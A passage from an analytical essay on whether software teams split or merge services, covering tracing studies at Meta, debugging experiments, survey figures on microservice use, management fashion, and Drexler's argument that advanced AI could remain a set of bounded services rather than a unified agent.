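A trace can also show where a delay occurred without showing why. The fraud check may have been slow because hundreds of other orders were ahead of this one, but those orders are recorded in separate traces. If a service collects several requests and handles them together, Dapper attributes all the work to one of them.

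### Meta's 18,500 services

Tracing also lets researchers study how predictable a large system is. In *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023) examined 22 months of Meta's service records and 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022. On that day, Meta had 18,500 services running as more than 12 million copies, with about 394,000 links between services that had communicated. The number of services depends heavily on what counts as one. One platform gave each machine-learning model it hosted a separate service name, and these names made up about 60 per cent of the total on an average day. Excluding that platform and an unusual scheduling system, Meta had 7,400 services.

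Most of the services looked simple from outside. The median service offered other programs only one endpoint (an operation they could call). The main website's front end, which was older than Meta's microservices, offered 11,359. But a service with one endpoint can still contain complicated code, so the number of endpoints is only a rough measure of how easy a service is to understand.

The system as a whole kept changing, so a diagram of the links between services would soon have been out of date. Over the 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared and about 90 per cent of them later disappeared, mostly because of the machine-learning platform. Among the other services, 40 per cent lasted the whole period and 8 per cent lasted less than a week.

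Huye and colleagues tested how well the names of a service and its endpoint predicted what would happen next. The endpoint where a request started was a poor predictor of the overall shape of its trace. For requests about customers' advertisements, half of the traces contained at most two service executions, but the largest contained 253,877.

Predictions about single steps worked better. Of the endpoints that called others, 72 to 82 per cent had one set of endpoints that they called more than half the time. But the names didn't predict how many calls a service would make, or whether it would make them one after another or at the same time.

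These results show that a simple service can belong to a system that is hard to predict, but not that a monolith would be more predictable. The researchers used only names, and a developer who could read the code would probably do better. The study also didn't include a monolith of Meta's size, where function calls might vary just as much.

It also found many gaps in the traces. Each Meta service can have its own rules about what to record, so a trace may begin partway through a request or stop early. In traces from a service that ranks posts, 80 per cent of the call paths that reached the third level ended at a service whose own work the trace hadn't recorded, though most of that service's traces didn't go that deep. Records from other companies have gaps too. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, could accurately reconstruct 58 per cent of the traces in the Chinese company Alibaba's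 2021 data when it discarded inconsistent traces, and 84 per cent when it used a repair tool. For the 2022 data, the figures were 86 and 99 per cent.

### How long faults take to find

In *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2018) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, who described 22 faults they had dealt with. Their systems had between about 50 and more than 1,000 microservices.

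Faults inside a single service took an average of about 8 hours to find and fix, compared with 20 hours for faults involving two services, 40 for three and 41 for more than three. These averages come from the study's list of individual faults; its text gives 9.5 hours for one service and 48 for more than three. The times are the practitioners' estimates, though the researchers asked them to check with colleagues and against their records. The faults also differed in kind, and several of those inside one service were simple display errors that might have been quick to fix in any system.

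The researchers classed ten of the 22 faults as interaction faults, which arise from the way services work together. After discussing them with the practitioners, they concluded that such faults were particular to microservices. That seems too strong, because parts of a monolith that run at the same time can also act in the wrong order.

Zhou and colleagues then reproduced all 22 faults in a train-ticket system they had built from 41 microservices. Six graduate students who knew the system looked for the faults with plain logs, with searchable logs and charts, or with those tools plus traces. No student debugged the same fault with more than one set of tools. With plain logs, faults inside one service took an average of 1.3 hours to debug, and faults in the interaction between services took 5.8 hours. With the tools that included traces, interaction faults took 3.0 hours. The students could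 not debug two faults caused by badly configured infrastructure with any of the tools.

One of the interaction faults gave some customers too small a refund when they cancelled a ticket, because one service failed to pass on a login token that others needed. Both kinds of log led the students to suspect the food-order service. The trace showed that the cancellation had also called a configuration service, and the student who followed the trace there found the suspicious refund rate.

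The researchers also built a tool that compares the trace of a failed request with that of a successful one. For nine interaction faults, it reduced the average debugging time from 3.2 hours to 2.1. Sometimes the two traces looked identical until the student added information about a service's state. The hardest fault involved several requests that interfered with one another, so comparing them one at a time revealed little.

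These figures are rough because the experiment involved only six students and one small system. They suggest that traces can reduce the time engineers lose when a fault crosses service boundaries. The experiment had no monolithic version of the ticket system, so it can't show how much of that time was lost because of the split.

### Experiments on comprehension and hidden dependencies

A direct test would give developers the same application as a monolith and as microservices, then ask them to explain it, change it and find its faults. Such experiments are hard to find, and most published experiments compare different designs for services instead. Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann (2024), in *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?*, gave 65 students and professionals short examples of interfaces and timed their answers to questions about them. In one example, a server refused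 a request, and half of the participants were shown only an error code, while the other half were also shown the explanation "Login Failed". Five of the six design patterns tested helped people answer faster or more accurately, but mostly by a small amount.

Bogner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 69 students had to extend a service-based system. Students whose version used certain design patterns were 12 per cent more efficient on average, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three tasks. The evidence that splitting a program makes it easier or harder to understand is therefore limited, and comes mainly from experience and from studies without a monolith for comparison.

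Abdelfattah and Cerny (2023) warn in *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* that teams often overlook dependencies between their services, even though changing one service can force changes in others. They propose extracting these dependencies from the code automatically. Some dependencies involve no messages between services. *Fostering Microservice Maintainability Assurance through a Comprehensive Framework* (2024) calls a dependency implicit when several services contain similar business rules. If the bookshop's order and shipping services both work out which customers get free delivery, a developer who changes the rule must change it in both places. A trace wouldn't show this dependency, because neither service calls the other.

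Finding all the dependencies may therefore require several kinds of records. *The Dependency Black Hole* (2026), a case study of 267 microservices, combines information from the code with task tickets and records of who owns each service. Its researchers also discussed their interpretations with the teams every two weeks. A monolith can contain duplicate rules too, but a developer can at least search all its code in one place.

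### Inspecting messages without reading the code

Service boundaries also help people who can't learn much from the code, perhaps because it belongs to another company or because, as with an AI model, reading it explains little. They can still examine the messages between services. In the bookshop, a proxy in front of the payment service could log every request, check that it came from the order service and block any charge over £500. Whoever writes these rules has to understand the payment service's interface but not its code.

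Dapper's designers hadn't expected it to be used for security checks, but Google's engineers used it to verify that programs authenticated and encrypted their calls properly, and that those with sensitive data didn't communicate with unauthorised parts of the system. Sigelman and colleagues thought such measurements gave more assurance than auditing the source code, since they show what a running program did. But Dapper could only report a forbidden call afterwards, and a sample of one request in 1,024 would miss most rare forbidden calls. Blocking a message requires a check on its path, such as a service mesh's sidecar or Chrome's browser process.

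A monolith can also log and check calls between its modules, but an intruder inside the program can bypass those checks. Separate services can exchange data without sending each other messages, for example through a shared database, and an inspector who watches only the messages will miss that exchange.

Even complete inspection can fail when the harm comes from a combination of normal messages. In the failed order, the shop had good reasons to reserve a book, charge a card, release a book and send an apology, but it harmed the customer by releasing her book and then charging her for it. Of the ten interaction faults in Zhou and colleagues' study, four came from operations or replies in the wrong order and two from too many requests. In one of those two, too many requests of one kind made requests of another kind time out, although no single request was faulty.

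Someone could cause this kind of harm deliberately. An intruder who controls the shipping service might request one customer's address every few seconds, as the service normally does, and eventually copy the whole list. The proxy could catch this by comparing the number of addresses requested with the number of parcels sent. A checker could prevent the wrongful charge by blocking payment for any order whose book the catalogue had already released. But the checker would have to track messages to both the payment and catalogue services, and someone would have to realise beforehand that the combination is harmful.

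## How common reconsolidation is

Segment, Istio and Prime Video merged services for reasons that could apply to many other teams, but nobody seems to know how many others have done the same. Researchers have found only a handful of documented cases. The industry's large surveys cover which technologies people use, not whether they have merged services. One widely circulated percentage seems not to come from any survey.

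### Four documented cases

Su, Li and Taibi (2024), in *From Microservice to Monolith*, looked for every published account of a company that had gone back from microservices to a monolith. They searched academic databases and found 295 different papers. Only three looked relevant from their titles and abstracts, and only one was relevant on a full reading. A Google search returned 198 results, of which they kept 22, and they found nine more articles by looking up the companies mentioned in those 22. Eight discussion threads on Reddit and Quora contained nothing useful. The resulting 32 documents described four cases: Segment, Istio, Prime Video and InVision.

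One paper in 295 is not an estimate of how often companies merge services, because the search also returned papers about splitting monoliths into microservices. The search terms were "microservice" and "monolith" together with words such as "migrate" and "refactor".

InVision made software for designers. According to Su and colleagues' summary of its account, a small "legacy" team was responsible for many code repositories, databases, programming languages and monitoring screens. Every service also needed servers, a database connection and somewhere to send its logs, and InVision had to pay for spare copies to keep each one available. The team had too many services to manage, so InVision merged some of them. As in the other three cases, one team was running several services and gained little from being able to release them separately.

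The review groups the companies' reasons under cost, complexity, scalability, performance and organisation. Cost appears in all four cases, but it covers different things. Prime Video was paying Amazon for every step of a workflow, while much of Segment's cost was its engineers' time. Performance appears only for Segment, and the review's explanation is partly wrong. It attributes the blocked queue to microservices, but a passage it quotes shows that Segment split its program into microservices because of the blocked queue.

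The earliest of these accounts dates from 2018, and the number rose sharply in 2023, when Prime Video published its account. Ten of the articles are about Prime Video, so although people were writing more about reconsolidation, many of them were writing about the same merger.

### The 42 per cent claim

Wondrasek (2026) gives a much larger number in *The Great Microservices Consolidation*, an article on the website of the software company SoftwareSeni. He writes that 42 per cent of organisations that adopted microservices are now merging them into larger units, and credits the figure to CNCF's 2025 annual survey. *The Great Microservices Reckoning*, on tianpan.co, gives the same percentage and source, but for organisations that have already merged "at least some services".

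Wondrasek describes 689 people who answered in autumn 2024 and says that 80 per cent ran Kubernetes in production. These details don't fit the 2025 survey, which found 82 per cent; the 80 per cent figure is from CNCF's 2024 survey. Neither CNCF's published findings for 2024 nor its full report for 2025 contains a result about merging services, so the claim as it circulates has no published result to support it. CNCF may have asked the question without publishing the answers, and only the questionnaires could rule that out.

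The 2024 survey did produce a 42 per cent figure, but it was for service meshes. According to CNCF (2025), the share of organisations using one fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024 because of concerns about operational overhead. Someone may have turned this into a claim about microservices, since the number and the survey match and tianpan.co also lists operational overhead among the reasons for merging. This is a conjecture. The matching percentages could be a coincidence, and Wondrasek's article gives different figures for service meshes, a fall from 18 to 8 per cent, taken from another survey.

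A decline in service meshes would be weak evidence that companies are merging services, since a company can remove the mesh's proxies and keep every service. Wondrasek reasonably argues that companies with fewer services have less need for a mesh, but he gives no data linking the two. Bollmann-Dodd (2025), in *State of Cloud Native Development Q3 2025*, suggests other explanations for the decline: meshes use a lot of processor time, other tools now include some of their functions, and specialist teams increasingly run them where other developers don't see them.

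Even if 42 per cent of adopters had merged some services, the total number of services could still be growing. A company with 100 services that merged two of them into one and created ten new ones would have "consolidated at least some services", but would now run 109. Atlassian grew from 15 services to more than 1,300, and could have merged dozens along the way.

### Microservice use in 2025 and 2026

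SlashData, the research firm that produced the other service-mesh figures, surveys developers around the world twice a year, and CNCF sponsors its reports on cloud software. In mid-2025, 46 per cent of backend developers, who write the programs that run on servers, said they had used microservices in the previous 12 months. In the next survey, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026, SlashData (2026) found 39 per cent. Several related technologies changed too:

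| Used by backend developers in the previous 12 months | Mid-2025 | Around January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API gateways (a shared entry point for requests to services) | 50% | 47% |
| Microservices | 46% | 39% |
| Observability tools (monitoring, logs and traces) | 28% | 21% |
| Event-driven architecture | 27% | 21% |
| Streaming and messaging services | 26% | 20% |
| Remote procedure calls | 15% | 17% |
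| Service meshes | 8% | 11% |

About 2,800 backend developers answered each time. If nothing had changed, two random samples of that size would usually differ by less than three percentage points, so the seven-point fall in microservices is probably not due to chance alone. It could still reflect a difference in who answered. If many companies had merged their services, the use of remote procedure calls and service meshes should also have fallen, but it rose slightly for both.

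SlashData suspects that developers increasingly deploy their programs through internal platforms that hide the technology underneath, so they no longer report using it. This is a good explanation for a fall in reported use of containers or Kubernetes, but a weaker one for microservices, because developers usually know whether their own program is released separately from the rest.

The percentages can't show how many teams merged services, even if every answer was accurate. If 46 of 100 teams use microservices one year and 39 do the next, seven may have gone back to a monolith while nobody adopted microservices, or 20 may have gone back while 13 others adopted them. A team that merged 50 services into five would still answer "yes" both times, so its merger wouldn't appear in the figures.

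The 39 per cent figure describes the start of 2026 and may not hold now. A newer edition, CNCF's *The State of Cloud Native Development Q3 2026* (2026), came out in November and describes cloud native development as growing. Faye (2026), in *Cloud-native developers top 21 million and lead in AI adoption*, reports more than 21 million cloud native developers, up from 19.9 million at the start of the year and 15.6 million in mid-2025.

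This growth doesn't show that microservices are spreading. In the two earlier editions, a backend developer counted as cloud native after using at least three of eleven technologies, which didn't include microservices. If the bookshop's engineers merged all their services into one program, ran it in a container on Kubernetes and kept their monitoring tools, they would still count as cloud native.

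### Containers are not microservices

A monolith can run in a container on Kubernetes, so figures for container or Kubernetes use don't directly measure microservice use. Writers often cite them as evidence about microservices because teams that run many services usually want both tools.

SlashData's figures on which technologies developers use together show only a loose connection between Kubernetes and microservices. Kubernetes users reported using microservices 1.39 times as often as backend developers in general. Since 39 per cent of all backend developers used microservices, this works out at about 54 per cent of Kubernetes users. Only about 38 per cent of microservice users reported using Kubernetes. Some of the rest may have used it without knowing, and others may have run their services on serverless platforms or ordinary machines.

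Estimates of container use also depend heavily on which developers are surveyed. SlashData had consistently found that more than 60 per cent of backend developers used containers. The figure dropped to 40 per cent by early 2026, largely because the firm had begun to count web backend developers, who tend to use ready-made services that hide the containers. It estimated that 58 per cent of the kind of developers it used to survey still used containers. SlashData's own reports are inconsistent about the drop. Bollmann-Dodd gives 52 per cent for mid-2025, but the next edition reports a fall of six points to 40 per cent, which implies an earlier figure of 46.

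In CNCF's annual survey, by contrast, 91 per cent of respondents ran containers in production in 2024, according to Wondrasek. He describes them as technical decision-makers at organisations that already used cloud native technology, so the high figure isn't surprising. These percentages may all be correct, but comparing the two surveys could make container use appear to have halved when it had hardly changed.

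### Disappointment and regret

According to Su and colleagues, companies hoped microservices would let them develop, deploy and scale their services independently. Many didn't get the benefits they expected, though several improved their performance and independence considerably. For these findings, Su and colleagues cite Soldani and colleagues' review of practitioners' articles, which traced most of the difficulties to the complexity of microservices. They also mention Taibi and Lenarduzzi's interviews with developers about bad practices in microservice systems.

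This work shows that some adopters are disappointed, but it doesn't measure what share of them regret their decision. Practitioners who write articles about their difficulties are not a random sample, and teams that are satisfied overall can still report bad practices. Su and colleagues did not question practitioners, but planned to do so in later research.

A survey would also need to measure regret and reconsolidation separately. Arnold Galovics, a practitioner quoted in the review, warned that moving from a monolith to microservices is much easier than moving back. If he is right, some teams are probably keeping services they regret creating because merging them would take too long. A survey that counted only completed mergers would miss those teams.

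Other teams merge services without regretting the split, as Prime Video's team did, or because two services keep changing together, as Lewis and Fowler advised. A high rate of merging could therefore mean that many companies made a mistake, or that their engineers were good at correcting small ones.

### Which mergers become public

The known cases are probably unusual. A company that combines two small services has little reason to write about it, and few people would read the article if it did. The Prime Video merger was news because the team worked for Amazon. Su and colleagues add that confidentiality rules stop many practitioners from publishing recent cases. Newman suggested that some companies may also keep quiet out of embarrassment.

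Failed mergers are even less likely to become public. Su and colleagues noticed that the articles they found described improvements after the merger but not its drawbacks. Twilio's account of Segment is a partial exception because it includes some drawbacks. But there seems to be no well-known account of a team that merged its services, found the result worse and split them again. Such teams may be rare, or they may not write about it.

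Four public cases are compatible with almost any rate of reconsolidation, because nobody knows what fraction of mergers become public. Suppose 10,000 organisations have adopted microservices. If one merger in ten becomes public, four public cases imply 40 mergers, or 0.4 per cent of adopters. If one in a thousand does, they imply 4,000 mergers, or 40 per cent, so the disputed figure of 42 per cent could be roughly right by chance.

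Vendors' articles describe more cases. Wondrasek writes that one company moved from microservices to a monolith and cut its monthly Amazon bill from $18,000 to $2,400, and that another went from 25 services to five and cut its infrastructure costs by 82 per cent. These cases have the same bias, because a small saving would not have made a good example.

Surveys have commercial sponsors too. Chronosphere, which sells monitoring software for microservice applications, commissioned an analyst firm to carry out the study reported in *Cloud native microservices applications set to grow significantly*. The firm questioned 378 professionals in North America, 89 per cent of whom worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Among organisations that built applications from microservices, 36 per cent used them for more than half of their applications in production. That figure may be accurate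 for large North American companies, but it is weak evidence about small ones, where a single team is more likely to run everything.

Sponsorship doesn't make a result false. CNCF benefits when people use Kubernetes, yet it has published figures that show declines in service mesh use and in reported microservice use. A sponsor may have more influence over which questions a survey asks than over its results. A company that sells tools for running services has more reason to ask how many customers plan to add services than to ask how many have been merging them.

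### How to measure the rate

A useful study would randomly select organisations that were running microservices on a particular date, regardless of what happened later, and follow them for several years. Random selection matters more than a very large sample. About 700 organisations would be enough to estimate the share that had merged services to within roughly four percentage points. Wondrasek quotes a similar margin of error for CNCF's 689 respondents, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for the fact that people interested in cloud technology are more likely to answer a survey about it.

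The researchers would also need a strict definition of a merger, such as two programs that a team used to deploy separately and now deploys as one. Deployment records would be more reliable than people's memories, but someone would have to interpret them. For example, most of the new service names in Meta's records later disappeared, largely because of one machine-learning platform. A service that disappears may have been merged, renamed or switched off. To find out which, researchers could check whether its code now runs inside another service, or ask the team that owned it.

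The researchers could test the 42 per cent claim by reporting the share of organisations that merged any services. They could separately report the share of all services that disappeared through mergers each year, which would show whether those organisations were making small corrections or rebuilding whole systems. They would also have to count new services and splits, because only the net change can show whether typical systems are becoming less divided. If they recorded each organisation's size and the number of teams behind each group of services, they could test whether single teams merge more often, as the four published cases suggest.

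## Whether the swings are fashion or engineering

Fashion may explain why companies split their programs and later merged some of the pieces, with engineers copying admired companies both times. The other possibility is that the best design changed with conditions such as the number of teams, the load, the price of computing or the quality of the tools. Even an accurate count of mergers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

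If fashion drives the swings, firms of every size should adopt the same design at about the same time and cite its famous users as a reason. If firms are instead responding to their own circumstances, a firm with fifty teams should usually choose a different design from a firm with one, and firms should change designs after those circumstances change.

### How a management fashion works

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) developed a theory about business techniques that also fits software. Investors, employees and others expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep replacing them with better ones. Often nobody can tell which methods are efficient, so managers adopt those that people believe are the latest advance. Consultants, management gurus, business magazines and business schools compete to supply them. In this theory, a fashion is a temporary shared belief, spread by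 these suppliers, that a technique is at the forefront of progress.

Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the 500 largest American companies adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that over 80 per cent of these adopters had dropped them by 1987. Promoters argued that Japanese firms had used quality circles during Japan's boom, so American firms should use them too. People have often recommended microservices in the same way, arguing that other companies should use them because Netflix does.

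Abrahamson warned that a rise and fall in popularity doesn't prove that a technique was a fashion. It may have spread because it solved a problem, then declined because the problem went away.

### Evidence that engineers followed a trend

Some engineers say they moved to microservices because others had. *Processes, Motivations, and Issues for Migrating to Microservices Architectures* (Taibi, Lenarduzzi and Pahl, 2017) reports interviews with 21 practitioners about why they had migrated. Fifteen mentioned easier maintenance and 15 mentioned scalability, but six said "because everybody does it". Those six typically rated this reason as fundamental, while scalability was typically rated only "slightly important". The six worried that choosing the wrong technology would put them out of the market within a few years.

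In *From Monolithic Systems to Microservices* (2019), Auer, Lenarduzzi and colleagues asked 52 practitioners why they had moved to microservices and collected 97 reasons. Maintenance came up 19 times, easier deployment 12 and team organisation 11. Copying other companies was a less common reason. Technical and operational motives also dominated in a later survey, *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (2024). But people may prefer to give technical reasons, and some of Auer's interviewees didn't check whether they had achieved their aims. Of the 16 who had counted bugs in the old system, four stopped counting them after the move.

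Sometimes the decision to move to microservices didn't depend on the individual system. *Microservices Migration in Industry* (2019), based on interviews about 14 systems, found that maintenance and scalability were the main motives, but that some companies had prescribed microservices as a general strategy.

Engineers may also choose a technology because it will look good in their next job application, a habit known as "résumé-driven development". *Résumé-Driven Development* (Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 591 people, about 90 per cent of them in Germany. Among the 558 who answered as developers or students, 82 per cent thought that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to employers. About 20 per cent had knowingly chosen a trending technology that wasn't ideal for the job.

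The survey is better evidence that people have a motive to choose trending technologies than that they act on it. Fritzsch and colleagues gave microservices as one example of a trending technology but didn't ask about them separately. When respondents ranked four influences on their choice of technology, with 4 as the most important, the system's requirements averaged 3.54 and trends 1.72. Employers also seem less impressed by trends than applicants believe. Among those who hire, 39 per cent preferred experience with established technologies and 20 per cent with the latest ones.

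Some early advocates tried to restrain the enthusiasm. Thoughtworks' *Microservice Envy* (2015) warned that teams were rushing into microservices without understanding the changes to development, testing and operations that they required. The consultancy advised starting with one or two services. Fowler, who worked there, complained in *Microservice Premium* (May 2015) that seemingly every session at a recent conference had been about microservices, and that teams were overlooking the extra cost and risk.

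Forecasts added to the pressure. In October 2018 the market-research firm IDC predicted that 90 per cent of all applications would feature microservices by 2022. Cisco repeated the figure in a brochure to urge customers to modernise their software. A narrower IDC forecast, in I-Connect007's *IDC Predictions Provide a Blueprint and Key Building Blocks*, covered only applications on cloud platforms. There seems to be no published check of either prediction. The broader forecast is hard to test because an old program with one small service attached might count as "featuring" microservices. But it looks far too high, given that only 39 per cent of backend developers reported using microservices around the start of 2026.

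### Advocates on the other side

The return to monoliths could become a fashion too. Hansson, who promotes what he calls the "majestic monolith", used the Prime Video merger as his latest example as soon as it became news. He also appeals to famous companies, pointing out that GitHub and Shopify run their main applications as monoliths. He accepts that services can suit very large companies, or a part of a program that needs much faster code.

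Richardson's *Microservices ate my application* (2025) argues that organisations blame microservices for their own mistakes. Richardson sells training in microservices, and Hansson created a framework whose promoters advertise Shopify's monolith, so a manager who hears only one of them will get a partial account.

### A release that many teams share

The best design can change without any change in fashion. Suppose several teams work on one program and release it together every week, and each team has a 5 per cent chance of blocking the release, perhaps because testers find a serious bug in its work. If the teams' chances of blocking it are independent, the release goes out unblocked 86 per cent of the time with 3 teams (0.95^3), but only 13 per cent of the time with 40 (0.95^40).

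Suppose also that every team loses a day when a release is blocked. With n teams, each loses an average of 1 − 0.95^n days a week. If each team had its own service, it would lose a day only when it blocked its own release, an average of 0.05 days a week. Splitting the program therefore saves each team 0.95 − 0.95^n days a week, but each team then spends an extra half day a week running its service.

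| Situation | Days saved per team by splitting | Extra days spent running a service | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 teams | 0.09 | 0.5 | one program |
| 10 teams | 0.35 | 0.5 | one program |
| 20 teams | 0.59 | 0.5 | separate services |
| 40 teams | 0.82 | 0.5 | separate services |
| 20 teams, better tests cut the chance of blocking to 1% | 0.17 | 0.5 | one program |
| 10 teams, better tools make services easier to run | 0.35 | 0.2 | separate services |

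With the original figures, splitting is worthwhile at 16 or more teams. A company that grows from 10 teams to 20 should split its program, but if layoffs take it back to 10, a single program becomes the better choice again. Better tools can favour either design, depending on whether they make shared releases more reliable or services easier to run.

The example leaves out a lot. Teams can sometimes remove a faulty change and release the rest. Moving between designs also takes work, so a company near the break-even point should probably keep its current design. Services may also take more work than the example assumes. Taibi and colleagues' interviewees reported that microservices took nearly 20 per cent more development effort, or about an extra day for every five. That is more than faster releases could ever save in this example. The interviewees still thought the move worthwhile, mainly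 because their systems became easier to maintain and scale.

### Telling the explanations apart

Either fashion or engineering could explain why many firms split their programs at the same time. Cloud computing and Kubernetes became available to everyone within a few years, so firms could have responded to the same improvements without copying each other. An engineer who mentions Netflix isn't necessarily following fashion, since they may have good reasons to think Netflix's problem resembles their own.

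Firms with a single team are a better test. In the example, a single team saves nothing by splitting its program and still pays the running cost. Nine of Auer and colleagues' interviewees worked for organisations with 50 employees or fewer, which may have had only a few teams. This fits the fashion explanation, but some small teams, such as Segment's, had other reasons to split.

The timing of changes within firms would be stronger evidence. Researchers could compare firms that had recently lost teams with similar firms that hadn't. Fashion would be the better explanation if both groups merged services at the same rate after a well-known article in favour of monoliths, whereas the firms' changed circumstances would be the better explanation if mostly the shrinking firms did. No such comparison seems to exist.

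Segment's history shows both fashion and engineering. In *Unpopular opinion*, French-Owen and Noonan (2019) recall that the idea of skipping the monolith was "alluring" to Segment, as it was to many startups. They also say that services solved a real problem at first, but growth later made them a burden. In the invented example, growth favours services because the number of teams grows, whereas at Segment one team had more and more services to maintain.

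Abrahamson expected the two kinds of cause to operate together. Changes in technology or the economy create a problem, and fashion influences which solutions managers hear about and how eagerly they adopt them. The solution may then cause the next problem. For example, centralised organisations give their parts too little freedom and decentralised ones lose control, so managers in each become receptive to the other arrangement. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, told critics that management fashions deserved serious study because they were not only a matter of psychology.

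The fashion for microservices also made them a better choice for later adopters, because as more firms adopted them, companies had more reason to build tools for them and more engineers learned to use them. The six practitioners who followed everybody else may therefore have made a reasonable decision.

The evidence suggests that conditions mostly explain why companies with many teams split their programs, and why the documented cases of merging services back together happened when they did. Fashion probably had more to do with some small firms adopting microservices and some teams creating more services than they could manage. How much each contributed across the industry is unknown.

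### AI coding tools and the size of a service

AI coding agents, which write, run and test code with little supervision, could change the conditions again. They can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they can more easily read a small service in full. Richardson's *GenAI-based software delivery needs a fast flow architecture* (2026) argues that microservices give agents the boundaries and quick feedback they need.

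*How does AI-based development change software architectures?*, a web agency's blog post, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an agent working on a modular monolith can follow a function to everything that calls it, while connections between services are harder to check. The post cites a 2026 study by Adnan and colleagues in which agents extended existing microservices. The agents' code passed between 50 and 76 per cent of unit tests (tests of small pieces of code), and errors were concentrated where services communicated. These second-hand figures don't include a monolith for comparison, so they can't show that agents would have done better with one. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) suggests that agents may find microservices difficult because each service has to work on its own and also fit its contracts with the others.

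Part of this disagreement is about where teams keep their code, not how they deploy it. If the code for several services is in one repository, an agent can read both sides of a connection between them, though it may still have to start several services to test a change. *Microskill Architecture* (2026) reports that agents tend to overwrite basic code and break design rules when nothing enforces strict boundaries. It proposes dividing the code into units that don't run as separate services, so agents may benefit from boundaries within the code without needing separate services.

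Agents could also change the numbers in the release example. If they write more faulty code and double each team's chance of blocking a release to 10 per cent, splitting saves each of ten teams 0.55 days, and services then take less time overall. If agents instead let ten teams do the work of 20, a single program takes less time. And if they take over much of the work of running services, even small companies might find it worthwhile to have several. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is largest, or compared the same agents on the same tasks in monolithic and split versions of one large application.

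## Whether the software record carries over to AI

AI coding agents may change how engineers divide ordinary programs. Whether AI systems themselves will stay divided is a separate question. Drexler argues that they could, drawing openly on software engineering.

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a LessWrong summary of Drexler, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator might need to know more history and engineering than any person, but it would still be a service because it takes in one text, returns another and stops. A service can also act in the world, as the software in a self-driving car does, if its task has limits.

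### Why Drexler expects services to be enough

Drexler starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single task needs every skill, and existing services can develop new ones. A unified agent would need all the same skills and a way to acquire more, so putting them in one agent hides the complexity without reducing it.

He also expects specialists to be easier to train. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns customer relations, because neither subject depends much on the other, and he thinks the same holds for machines. Separating development from use also helps. A company can collect experience from thousands of self-driving cars, train better software centrally and test it before any car receives it.

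Drexler thought somebody would probably build a unified agent unless others prevented it, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. But he claimed that such an agent would add little practical value.

The lesson Drexler takes from software is mainly about modularity and separating what a part does from how it works, which is close to Parnas's information hiding. He expected complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". Istio stayed modular when its developers combined its services into istiod, because the code and the contracts between the parts stayed the same. Mergers like this are therefore weak evidence against Drexler's view.

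### The case for unified agents

The disagreement is older than Drexler's report. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky argued that people should by default picture advanced AI as a tool, not an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would not be trivial to build, and that building one was not obviously the approach developers would or should take. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI systems that only inform people will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than ones that act for themselves and learn how to learn. Gwern reasons that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards.

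Some of the AI services Drexler describes also take actions, so an argument that AI systems will act more doesn't by itself count against his view. It would count against his view if the most useful systems also had to learn across all tasks or choose their own tasks.

Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Shah, the critic Hanson quoted as expecting unified agents to win in the end, thought services would come first because systems built from designed parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power.

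Four years after his report, Drexler reconsidered it in light of large language models. He had imagined a specialised system for each specialised service, but a single model could now translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code. He accepted that this weakened his argument from complexity significantly but not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still thought a unified agent would be riskier and harder to develop than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, and he knew of no persuasive argument that it would be more valuable.

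### Two opposite arguments from the same record

Someone who has read about Prime Video and HongMeng might argue as follows:

1. Pressure for speed and low cost merges software services.
2. The boundaries between AI services are of the same kind.
3. No stronger reason keeps AI services apart.

Therefore AI services will merge.

Someone who has read about Chrome and Amazon could reply with a mirror image:

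1. The need for security and for independent teams keeps software services apart.
2. The boundaries between AI services are of the same kind.
3. No stronger reason pushes AI services together.

Therefore AI services will stay apart.

Both arguments are based on events in software but reach opposite conclusions. The record isn't enough to choose between them until someone specifies which boundary is in question, what drawbacks it has and what it protects.

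Cost pressure has not led engineers to merge software services in general. It is more accurate to say that it leads them to merge parts when the boundary between those parts adds a lot of overhead compared with the work behind it and little else depends on keeping it. HongMeng's engineers merged two services that constantly exchanged messages but left the drivers in separate processes. Segment and Istio merged services mostly to save people work, and the number of services at Atlassian grew.

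The opening claim of the mirror argument needs a similar limit. Security and team independence preserve boundaries only where the threat is serious or where many teams would otherwise get in each other's way. Chrome's developers accepted higher memory use because a stranger's web page might attack a bank's page. Segment gave up protection against crashes, and its single team had little use for independent releases.

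The revised premise about overhead gives mixed results when applied to AI. If a large model takes five seconds to do its part of a job and a message to it takes half a millisecond, the message adds 0.01 per cent to the time. Merging the processes would therefore save almost no time.

Reading the same material repeatedly can take much more computation. If five AI services each have to read 100,000 words of notes, they process 500,000 words in total, whereas one model might read the notes once and do all five parts. But if each service needs only its own 5,000 words, the five together read 25,000, and a single model that has to read all 100,000 does four times as much reading. Whether a merger saves computation therefore depends heavily on how much information the parts share, as it did for HongMeng's file system and memory manager.

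### Four ways to split an AI system

The claim that boundaries in AI systems are the same kind as those in software is harder to assess, because an AI system can be split in at least four ways.

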